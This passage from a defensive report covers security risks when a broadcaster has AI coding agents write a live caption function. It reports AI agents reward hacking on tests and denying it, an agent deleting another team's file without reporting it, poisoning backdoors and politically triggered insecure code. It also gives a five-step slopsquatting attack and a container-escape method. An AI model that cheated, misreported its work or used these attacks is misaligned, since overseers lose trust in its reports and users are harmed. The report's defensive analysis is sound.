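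These rates don't apply to software in general, because Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases and every task is set where human programmers had already made a serious mistake. Agents do better on BaxBench, which covers more ordinary work. Its 392 tasks cover 28 web services, each to be written in up to 14 programming frameworks. *BaxBench* (2025) found that even the leading models of the time rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the strongest closed models succeeded in 56.2 to 58.5 per cent of attempts, and the strongest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, in 40.4 to 52.5 per cent.

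The same review also tested the October models on SusVibes, a benchmark from *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) made up of 186 requests for new features in large existing programs. Each leading model's pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. Models are clearly improving, and *Beyond Passing Tests* found that the stronger ones write safer code by default. But a buyer who judges an agent by whether its programs work will still greatly overestimate their security.

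Reminding the model to write secure code helps a good deal. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for it, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent, and nearly as many of its programs worked as before. Two other models gained 16 to 17 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro gained only one. The orchestrator should add such a sentence to every request, because an operator in a hurry will forget it. Most tasks still remained insecure, and the reminder made almost no difference to the two weaknesses at the bottom of the table.

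An agent may also copy mistakes from the channel's existing code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task twice in real C and C++ projects, once where similar code elsewhere in the project was safe and once where it was unsafe. Across 20 such pairs, the unsafe code lowered the share of secure results by 35.4 percentage points on average. The models included the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 96 web tasks, where the neighbouring programs were separate applications, unsafe neighbours lowered the share by only 3.4 points compared with having none.

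Telling the agents to be wary of existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it. When the existing code was safe, the new code improved. A channel can use this by giving the agent one checked media function as its example and blocking its access to old plug-ins. The folder permissions for the caption job limit only what the agent may change, so someone has to set its read access separately.

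### When the model itself is unsafe

Someone could build the flaw into the language model. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain word or phrase, the trigger, appears in its input. An attacker could plant a backdoor by publishing documents that a developer later collects as training data.

A small number of planted documents can compromise a language model even when its training set is large. Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The largest training set was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, yet the attack needed nearly the same number of poisoned documents.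 An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the data. The experiment makes such an attack on a commercial coding model more plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone has carried one out, and today's leading models are far larger than those tested.

A related experiment suggests that the subject of a programme could affect the security of its software. The security company CrowdStrike had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write code under standing instructions that mentioned various places, groups and employers. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that 50 coding tasks were each run five times under 121 different settings, for a total of 30,250 tests. According to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the model produced vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the instructions contained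 no such mentions. When the instructions placed the work at an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 per cent.

CrowdStrike suspected that this behaviour was a side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese content laws, The Hacker News (2025) reported, and did not find that anyone had planted it. It also stressed that the words raise the average rate of insecure code but don't make every program insecure. DeepSeek-R1 is an old model, so the percentages are out of date. Still, a caption function for a documentary about Tibet could contain more flaws than one for a cookery programme, and the preview monitor would not show the difference.

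A simple precaution is to leave the broadcast's subject out of the request to the agent. The request has to specify English commentary and Polish captions, but it can give a production number instead of a title. This won't help against a backdoor triggered by an ordinary word, and testing won't reliably find one because the testers don't know which word to try. The channel can have a model from another developer read the code, since that model is less likely to contain the same backdoor. The channel can also limit what the finished code is able to access.

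### Code that passes its tests without doing the job

Suppose the channel tests the caption function on a two-minute recording and compares its output with a translator's version. An agent that can open the translator's file can write a program that displays those lines at the right moments. The program would pass the test perfectly but produce no captions for a live match. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test with information it was not supposed to have.

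The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report this.

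| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking is useful for choosing between models at opposite ends of the table, but not between neighbours. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. A broadcaster also needs to ask which model a vendor's agent uses and whether the vendor can replace it without notice, because two models from the same company can differ greatly.

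How often an agent cheats depends as much on the conditions it works under as on the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told the agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that then saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 per cent of the agents cheated.

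The last figure is a concern for a channel that uses a reviewer to send bad versions back for repair, because the rejected version stays in the agent's history and may serve as a model for the next attempt. Vaid studied teams of agents, so the result may not fully apply to one agent working alone. Restarting the agent without the rejected code is still a sensible precaution, although it discards any useful work from the session.

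Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The channel should keep the translator's file and the test program where the agent can't read or change them, and hold back a second recording for the final test. A person in the control room can also take ten seconds to speak an unexpected sentence into a test microphone and see whether it appears in Polish. A program that only displays prepared captions would fail this test.

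### From scanning to formal proof

Automated scanning comes first because it is fast enough to run on every version. A static scanner reads the code without running it and looks for known patterns, such as a command that the program assembles from text. It will find many of the FFmpeg mistakes. It can't determine whether the control page needs a login without a written rule, because a page that is open on purpose looks the same in the code. The channel should therefore add a few rules to the scanner, for instance that a media function may not open a control page without the channel's standard login.

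Wu and colleagues chose not to grade their benchmark with scanners because scanners match patterns instead of observing behaviour. They also had to rewrite many existing security tests that inspected a program's text, since code could sometimes pass them just by including certain comments. A test that attacks the running program is much harder to pass by accident.

The most useful attack to test on a media function is a malformed stream. A program called a fuzzer takes a valid recording, changes bytes and lengths in thousands of ways, feeds the results to the function, and checks for crashes. Engineers can add cases from their own experience, such as a frame with the wrong height, a clock that jumps backwards, a stream that stops in the middle of a picture, or a name with a semicolon in it. They should run all these tests on a copy of the function with no connection to the live network. The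 channel can prepare the streams once and reuse them for every new function, so the test fits into two hours even if a thorough one would run all night.

Another language model can then review the code. In tests on C and C++ projects, agents that had just written insecure code identified the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases when Sun and colleagues asked them to review it. When asked instead to explain their choices, the agents attributed the flawed choice to another place in the code in 76.5 per cent of cases. A model evidently uses its security knowledge more when asked to, so a separate review is worthwhile even if the channel has only one model.

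The reviewer should see the code and the request but not the agent's explanation, which may lead it to accept a flaw as intentional. It should also work from a copy of the code without comments, because comments, like error logs, can contain planted instructions. Like the caption translator, the reviewer should have no tools.

Human reviewers are the scarcest kind. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the missing code averaged 155 lines when agents filled in functions and 4,120 lines when they rebuilt a large part of a program. At an assumed rate of 200 lines an hour, an engineer would need about 45 minutes to review the smaller job and more than 20 hours to review the larger one. Nobody could read 4,120 lines if kick-off were two hours away, and an engineer who approved them anyway would be relying on a summary instead of the code itself.

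The engineer's time is better spent on the code that interacts with anything outside the program, whether by reading a stream, opening a page on the network, starting another program or sending data to an outside service. In a small caption function, this may be a few dozen lines. When the agent repairs something, the engineer needs to see exactly what changed, because a later version can reintroduce a vulnerability that an earlier one had fixed. This review requires someone who can read code, so a station that uses Barix's framework because it has no programmer would have to hire someone to do it.

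A channel could keep the agent's program on the preview monitor, and off the air, if the program is too long for an engineer to check before the match. This limit would also push the agent towards using existing functions and give the vendor a reason to supply good ones.

#### What a proof covers

A formal proof covers all inputs of a stated kind, whereas testing tries only a sample. Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for almost all ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

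Their method starts from existing fuzzing tests for these libraries. An automatic step turns each test into a precise statement, roughly that the program will not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Claude then writes a proof of the statement in the language of Rocq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Nobody therefore has to trust Claude's reasoning. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the total length of the proofs as 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and prepared repairs for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML, the format of many subtitle files.

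This guarantee is close to ideal for video stream parsers because it rules out the oversized frame and every variation on it. But it applies only to 239 entry points in the libraries and to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Studio servers mostly use other processors, for which the compiler produces different machine code. A program can also call a proven library in a way the proofs don't cover.

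A proof also covers only the statement someone chose to prove. A caption function can satisfy "does not crash on any input" while displaying nothing or leaving its control page open. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that proofs have become easier to produce, so the difficulty now lies in writing the right statement and describing the program accurately. In one test they cite, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd, a database that Kubernetes relies on. Claude returned essentially a textbook version of the underlying method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Across leading models, such descriptions were almost always formally valid but matched the real program only about 46 per cent of the time.

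The objection is sound, although Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification. It applies less to the 123 libraries, because those proofs are about the compiled code itself and the statements they prove come from existing tests. It would apply fully to an agent that wrote the caption function, a description of it and a proof about the description, all before kick-off. If a vendor advertises "formally verified" functions, a channel should ask which property the vendor has proved and for which version of the code.

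### How many flaws get through

A channel that deploys many agent-written functions can be very likely to let a serious flaw through, even if its review catches most of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a channel deploys 50 functions over a season, each has a 20 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and review catches 80 per cent of flaws. On average, 50 × 0.20 = 10 functions will have a flaw, and 10 × 0.20 = 2 of those will get through. Each function has a 0.20 × 0.20 = 4 per cent chance of reaching the network with an undetected flaw, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent.

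That calculation assumes the reviewer is equally good at finding every flaw. If the writer and the reviewer learned from much the same material, the reviewer may tend to miss the flaws the writer makes. In the table, "shared blind spots" means the reviewers miss half of the flaws altogether and catch 80 per cent of the rest.

| Review | Flawed functions expected to get through | Chance of at least one |
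|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, no shared blind spots | 2.0 | 87% |
| Two reviewers, no shared blind spots | 0.4 | 33% |
| One reviewer, shared blind spots | 6.0 | 99.8% |
| Two reviewers, shared blind spots | 5.2 | 99.6% |

A second, independent reviewer catches four fifths of the flaws the first one misses. If both reviewers tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, the second catches few of them, however many hours of computing it uses.

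The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that models' blind spots overlap. If the six models had succeeded or failed independently, all six would have failed to produce working and secure code in about 107 of the 450 tasks. They all failed in 252. This is evidence about writing code, not reviewing it, and some tasks were hard for every model. But the models also differed in useful ways. At least one succeeded in 44 per cent of tasks, compared with 25.1 per cent for the best single model, and exactly one model succeeded in 62 tasks.

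A channel that uses two reviewers should therefore use models from different developers or, better, two different methods. A fuzzer doesn't rely on a language model's assumptions about what a stream will look like, and a simple rule that blocks any control page without a login works regardless of what any model has learned.

### The case that AI makes software safer

Wu and colleagues gave their tasks only to agents, so there is no human score to compare against, and the benchmarks can make agents look worse than human engineers. A caption function that a tired engineer writes in two hours might well be worse than the agent's.

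AI also finds flaws faster than any team of people could. Anthropic reported in an early update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding vulnerabilities in important software, that its model Mythos Preview had flagged an estimated 6,202 serious flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6 per cent were real, though only 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. With so few false alarms, an engineer can reasonably take every finding seriously.

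Repairs have taken longer when those who find a vulnerability rely on other people to fix it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, about 12 per cent. Companies can repair their own code much faster. CyberScoop reported that customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product, had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

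The caption function belongs to the channel, so the agent can repair it as soon as a reviewer finds a flaw. This is an advantage over equipment whose owner waits months for an update. But before a match, every repaired version needs new tests and approval. If the reviewer finds a missing login at 19:50, the agent may repair the function by 19:55, leaving the channel no time to check it.

AI review is therefore easiest to justify for software that stays in use. After the match, the channel can run malformed streams through the caption function all night and have several models search it for flaws. An engineer can then review the code when no producer is waiting for it, and add the repaired version to the catalogue.

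## Controlling the packages, container images and models the new code brings in

Even a complete review of the agent's program covers only a small part of the code that will run. The agent may write a few hundred lines for the caption function, but those lines call other people's libraries, which call further libraries. These are dependencies, meaning outside code that a program needs. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, cite an earlier finding that installing an average package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

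### What comes with the caption function

| Part | What it does for the captions | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Language packages | Join the parts and call the translation service | An attacker takes over a popular package, or the agent picks one with a similar name |
| FFmpeg or GStreamer | Decode and convert sound and pictures | An outdated version has a known flaw that a malformed stream can exploit |
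| Speech and translation models | Turn the commentary into Polish text | A copied model under a familiar name contains altered files |
| Base container image | Supplies the operating system files | The label "latest" points to a different image tomorrow |
| GPU driver | Gives the models access to the graphics processor | A flaw exposes the whole server, because the driver runs with the system's highest rights |
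| The agent's own tools | Search, build and deploy | A new version of a tool copies the agent's credentials |

Python and npm packages may contain a script that runs during installation, with the same rights as the program that installs them. If the build system holds a key for publishing container images, the script can read that key before any scanner checks the package.

Whole programs are often installed in a similar way. The README of Eyevinn's media engine Strom recommends a one-line command that downloads an installation script from the web and immediately runs it. The script fetches the latest release and the GStreamer libraries. There is no sign that Strom's script is unsafe, but if an agent puts this command in its build instructions, each rebuild will run whatever the script contains at that time.

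Some older model file formats can contain code that runs when the caption function loads the model. A channel can require a format such as safetensors, which stores only numbers and their labels, but this doesn't protect against a backdoor in the numbers themselves.

The agent should not be able to change the GPU driver. If the speech model fails because the driver is too old, the agent may try to restore the captions by updating the driver. Every function on the server uses the same driver, so the update could stop the live graphics.

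### How an invented name becomes an attack

A language model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist, because it generates a likely name without looking it up. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes how an attacker can use this. The attack has five steps when applied to the caption function.

1. The attacker asks several models for many programs and collects the package names that don't exist.
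2. The attacker registers one of these names on PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and uploads malicious code. This takes only an email address, and PyPI does not review first-time uploads.
3. The operator asks for Polish captions, and the agent's model invents the same name.
4. The build system finds a package with that name and installs it.
5. The attacker's code runs, either during installation or when the caption function starts.

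The attack is called slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation. Churilov estimates that collecting the names with a sweep like his would cost only about $1,160.

The best-known measurement of how often models recommend nonexistent packages is already dated, because it tested 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. Spracklen and colleagues analysed 576,000 code samples and presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7 per cent of the recommended packages did not exist. The average was 5.2 per cent for commercial models and 21.7 per cent for open ones.

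Churilov gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. The open model no longer did worse than the others, but the best result was no better than the best from 2024. The five models had 104 invented package names in common. Registry rules block some of these names, but an attacker who registered one of the rest could reach users of several AI companies.

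Most invented package names are still unregistered. Of the 2,282 names Churilov checked, someone had registered 25, or about 1 per cent, within roughly six months. At least one of those packages carried malware. If 4 per cent of package mentions are invented and 1 per cent of invented names are later registered, about one mention in 2,500 leads to such a package. This estimate is rough because an attacker would choose the invented names that recur most often, and some registrations come from researchers. The models' output also included at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

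Checking that a package exists is useful but not sufficient. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models small enough to run on a local computer. A broadcaster might choose such models to keep its material on its premises. Half of the suspicious names they found already belonged to low-quality packages that resembled well-known projects, so an existence check would have accepted them.

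Churilov did not test agents that can search a package registry, and such access could eliminate most invented package names. The usual install command returns an error if nobody has registered the invented name, but not if an attacker has, which is the only case that matters for security.

### Old versions and untrusted sources

An agent can choose a genuine package and still get a version with a known flaw. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, examined 117,062 dependency changes in popular open-source projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability in 2.46 per cent of cases, compared with 1.64 per cent for people. A patched version was available in about 87 per cent of the cases where agents chose a vulnerable one.

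The agents and people may have worked on different tasks, so this comparison doesn't prove that agents choose worse. Still, the agents' changes introduced more vulnerabilities than they fixed (924 against 826), while the human changes introduced 659 and fixed 1,975.

Outdated versions are much more common than versions with known flaws. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two recent agents 60 programming tasks, three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an outdated version in 29 per cent of the runs that used the expected package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39 per cent. The agents did well when they used a command that looks up the newest version in the registry. They did worst with GitHub Actions, which are ready-made steps for automated builds. There they wrote version labels from memory, and every label was out of date.

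The YUL tool checks each package before the agent can save its list of dependencies. It blocks package names that don't exist and any version rule that excludes the latest release. With YUL installed, the agents ended on the latest release in 93 and 96 per cent of the runs that had started with an old one. DeepSeek sometimes treated YUL's correction as a possible prompt injection, because the suggested version was newer than anything in its training data. An orchestrator that corrects an agent should therefore identify itself as the source and block the old version even if the agent rejects the correction.

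Bagmar and Saraf tested how nine combinations of a model and the agent program around it respond when somebody plants a bad package choice in a project's documentation. Nearly all caught obvious misspellings, but none refused a version with a known vulnerability in any of 270 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 often named the flaw after installing the package, which would be too late if the package ran a malicious script.

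The program running the model mattered as much as the model. Opus 4.8 refused a package from an untrusted server in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 runs in GitHub's Copilot CLI. With another model and a different untrusted server, Copilot CLI did better. A broadcaster therefore has to test the product it intends to buy, because results for the same model in another product may not apply.

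Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused one package two times out of ten, and ten times out of ten when explicitly told to check versions. A reminder to check names and sources had no effect on version checking. The channel can give the agent all these instructions but should rely on a fixed check that runs before installation.

### From stolen tokens to worms

In the most damaging recent attacks, the package name was correct but the newest version was malicious. One target was LiteLLM, a Python library for sending requests to many language models. A caption function might well use it for translation.

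The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that looks for known vulnerabilities and that many companies run in their build systems. According to Trend Micro, an attacker stole an access token from the Trivy project in late February 2026. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced the project's credentials, but not all at the same time. On 19 March, attackers used credentials that were still valid to redirect 76 of 77 version labels of a Trivy component to malicious code. Build systems that requested any of those versions then received the attackers' program.

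LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, and the attackers obtained a token for publishing on PyPI. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they used the exposed access to publish versions of LiteLLM and another package, telnyx, that collected passwords and keys during installation. LiteLLM's *Security Update* puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate because it runs the registry.

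In October, attackers compromised LiteLLM again, using a leaked master key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens and take over the release process (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they could both submit and approve the malicious packages, which reached users through PyPI and Docker. Failure to replace all credentials contributed to both LiteLLM attacks and to the Cline compromise.

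A worm automates the whole cycle. Shai-Hulud spread through npm in September 2025, and a new version followed that November. The largest later case, ChainDrop, began on 4 August 2026, when attackers took over the account of a maintainer of the storage library keyv. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) names Deliveroo, Picsart and Qlik among the organisations with compromised packages, but no broadcaster.

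According to Microsoft, ChainDrop's installation script searched the computer for credentials, including keys for cloud accounts and Kubernetes. If it found an npm publishing token, it spread by downloading every package the token could change, adding itself to each, raising the version number slightly and publishing the result. It could also add itself to the settings of Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code, so that opening an infected project later could restart the malware. A channel should therefore stop its agent from loading settings files that arrive with outside code.

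| Attack | How it got in | Reach | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Publishing token exposed through Trivy | More than 119,000 downloads | First report after 1 h 19 min, quarantine after 2 h 32 min |
| telnyx, March 2026 | The same route | No figure published by PyPI | First report after 1 h 45 min, quarantine after 3 h 42 min |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | Stolen maintainer account, then stolen tokens | 444 packages in under four hours | Public analysis the same day |
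| MALFEX, from August 2023 | Eight packages that were malicious themselves | 40,000 downloads | Press report in October 2026 |

The ChainDrop count comes from *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), and the MALFEX figures come from *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026). People noticed the hijacked popular packages within hours, but the campaign that included the obscure ones lasted more than three years.

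Such attacks have become frequent. Besides ChainDrop in August and LiteLLM in October, Microsoft reported a compromise of the AsyncAPI packages in July, and a single worm hit both npm and PyPI in September. According to *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), that worm activated when somebody ran the infected code and did not need an installation script. Turning off installation scripts would therefore not have stopped it.

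### Tools and models from marketplaces

The agent's own tools are dependencies too. Agents are often configured to download MCP servers, the programs that provide these tools, from npm or PyPI at each start. If the settings don't specify a version, an update can turn a tool the channel has already approved into a hostile one. The new version could spy on the agent, steer it, or steal any key the channel has given the tool.

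Many agents also accept skills, which are files of written instructions for a particular kind of task. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes how an attacker can use a skill to steer an agent towards a chosen package. *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026) describes a skill whose harmless-looking text is intended to make the agent invent more package names. This attack is harder to spot because a reviewer would find no malicious package in the skill. The safest choice for the caption job is to load only skills the channel's engineers have written.

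The model catalogue in swXtch.io's AI Router lets operators try several models in the same live chain and compare their accuracy, delay and cost, according to TV Tech. Such a comparison would probably not reveal a backdoor in a speech model.

Curation helps only if somebody checks the models and keeps them from changing afterwards. A buyer should ask swXtch.io who tests each model and whether the catalogue stores a fixed copy. The buyer also needs to know where the model runs, because the channel can't check which version a provider runs on its own servers.

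### What the controls stop and what they cost

The strongest control against wrong names is an approved internal mirror, a server that holds copies of the packages, images and models the channel has accepted. The build system can download only from this server, so the build fails if the agent invents a name. Someone has to accept each package and keep the copies current, so an agent that needs a new library at short notice will usually have to work without it.

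The mirror must replace the public registries, because adding it as an extra source can increase the risk. In one scenario from Bagmar and Saraf, a project needed a private package from an additional server, which also offered a fake version 99.0.0 of pytest, a common testing tool. The installer compared both sources and selected the fake because it had the higher version number. An outsider could attack a channel in the same way by publishing a package to a public registry with the name of one of the channel's private packages and a higher version number.

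Fixed versions prevent surprise updates only if the build system checks a hash, a fingerprint that changes when any part of the file changes. The Trivy attackers moved version labels, so builds that relied on the labels received the wrong code. Checking a hash would have exposed the change. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took whatever version was latest, while LiteLLM reports that the March attack didn't affect its official Docker image because the image used fixed versions. However, a fixed version stays vulnerable until somebody updates it, and a matching hash doesn't show that the file was safe in the first place.

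A waiting period keeps new releases out of the mirror for some days so that others have time to find any malware in them. Even one day would have excluded the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx releases from March. A seven-day wait gives a wider margin, but it delays fixes by a week and would have done little against MALFEX.

Waiting to install new package releases works only if others find the malware first. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from concerned users, some of whom may have found the malware on their own machines. Researchers also scan new packages without using them in production, so detection doesn't depend entirely on victims. A broadcaster has a good reason to wait because it has a live signal to protect.

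Waiting conflicts with YUL's rule. During those two and a half hours in March, a check that accepts only the latest release could have made an agent replace a safe version of LiteLLM with the poisoned one. A better rule is for the mirror to offer the newest version that is at least seven days old and has no known serious vulnerability.

Building without internet access limits what a malicious installation script can do. The build system first copies the approved files from the mirror, then disconnects and installs them. A script that steals a key cannot send it out, and the build machine should hold no valuable keys anyway. ChainDrop's script also had to download a program called Bun to run its main code (Trent, 2026, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*). However, some legitimate packages download extra files during installation and will fail until an engineer adds those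 files to the mirror.

Signed build records, also called provenance, identify the source code and build system that produced a package. They help expose a release that somebody uploaded outside the normal process. However, the first ChainDrop attackers put their code into keyv's real source and used its real release process, so the malicious versions carried valid signatures that correctly showed their origin. Checking these records takes little time once the tools are in place, but many packages don't have them.

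A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of every component in a program. It lets a channel find out within minutes which of its functions contain a library named in a new security warning, though it doesn't stop attacks by itself. The build system should generate the list from the finished container image for each version, rather than have the agent write it, because the agent may have forgotten a component or changed one during a repair.

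That list can still omit a package that ran during the build but left nothing in the image. Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep told Muncaster that organisations should treat any installation of an infected package as a possible theft of credentials, even if they never use the package. The channel should also record everything the build system downloads.

### A security fix two hours before kick-off

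Suppose the developers of FFmpeg publish a fix at noon for a flaw that lets an attacker take over the program with a malformed stream. At 18:00, two hours before kick-off, the agent builds the caption function with last month's FFmpeg, and the scanner rejects the build. The mirror will hold back the fixed version for seven days.

Skipping the wait would be risky because malware can look like an urgent fix. ChainDrop published its infected packages as small updates with slightly higher version numbers. The fix is already six hours old, longer than either malicious release stayed on PyPI in March, but two cases are weak evidence for a six-hour rule.

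The engineer should first find out whether an attacker can reach the flaw. If the caption function receives only video from the channel's own mixer, a malformed stream from outside would normally not get through the mixer to reach it. In that case, the channel can keep the old FFmpeg for the evening, with a written exception that expires after the match, and update it when the waiting period ends.

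If the function reads a feed directly from the arena or the internet, the old version is too dangerous to keep using. An engineer can let one exact version through early, after confirming the fix in FFmpeg's own security notice and finding the matching change in its public source code. Microsoft found that many ChainDrop releases had no matching change in the public source code, although the first ones did. The engineer could also copy only the fix into the version the channel already trusts. The fix may be just a few lines that a person can read, but copying it requires someone who knows the library.

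Either way, the new build needs the malformed-stream tests and a fresh approval. If these can't be finished before 20:00, the captions stay on the preview monitor, and the match can go ahead without them. The decision would be harder if the flaw were in the main encoder, because the channel couldn't leave that out. It might have to accept the new version sooner or receive the arena feed through different equipment.

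The agent must not be able to grant the exception. According to PyPI's guidance, a single option in the installation command turns off the waiting period. An agent trying to repair a failed build could easily add that option, so the mirror has to enforce the wait. PyPI also notes that the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the waiting period for security fixes by default. A broadcaster that uses either tool should check this setting before relying on the wait.

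### What the EU Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, puts legal duties on companies that sell software and connected equipment in the European Union. Its reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. As adopted, its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Importers and distributors have lighter duties. The law covers any vendor that sells a vision mixer, an orchestrator or an installed agent in the EU, even if the vendor is based elsewhere. It generally doesn't cover a service that runs only in the cloud, unless the service is part of a product that needs it to work.

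Manufacturers must take due care that third-party components, including open-source ones, do not weaken the product. They may not sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must keep a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format, repair vulnerabilities without delay, and provide free security updates. This support normally has to last at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If they find a flaw in a component, they must tell its maintainer.

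A broadcaster that has an agent write a caption function for its own use is generally not a manufacturer under the Act, because it isn't putting the function on the market. The broadcaster may become one if it sells or licenses the function to another channel. Developers who publish open-source code without a commercial purpose do not have a manufacturer's duties, and organisations that support such projects have fewer duties than manufacturers.

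The required bill of materials only has to list top-level dependencies. That may not be enough for an attack such as ChainDrop, because small libraries like keyv are often installed as dependencies of other packages. The manufacturer also doesn't have to publish the list. A broadcaster buying an agent or orchestrator should therefore use the contract to require a complete list for every release and set a deadline for telling the channel when a listed component turns out to be compromised.

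## Isolating new code and connecting it to the on-air path

Code that has passed every check can still be hostile or faulty, so the channel needs to know what harm the caption function could do to other functions before running it. The caption function may share a processor, memory and a graphics card with other functions on its server. Once connected, it also shares the network, the directory of devices and the clock.

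### What a container keeps apart

All containers on a server use the same kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. The kernel limits each container to its own files, programs and network connections. This keeps most ordinary bugs from affecting other containers, but a flaw in the kernel, or in the software that sets up the containers, can give one container control of the whole machine.

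The caption function depends on such software because it needs the graphics processor (GPU). On servers with NVIDIA cards, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives the container access to the card. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a malicious container could use a flaw in the toolkit to gain full administrator access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

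When a container starts, the toolkit runs small helper programs, called hooks, on the server itself with administrator rights. In the vulnerable versions, a hook inherited settings from the container image, which could include one that makes a program load a chosen library before it does anything else. An attacker could put a hostile library in the image and add that setting, and the hook would then run the library outside the container. This took only three lines of image instructions, and an agent's build files are usually much longer. Testing the captions would not reveal the problem, because the attack happens before the caption program starts.

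NVIDIA has fixed the flaw, so it threatens only servers with an old version of the toolkit. In July 2025 CISA had no record of anyone exploiting it, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025). The flaw is still a good reason not to rely on a container as the only barrier between new code and a live mixer.

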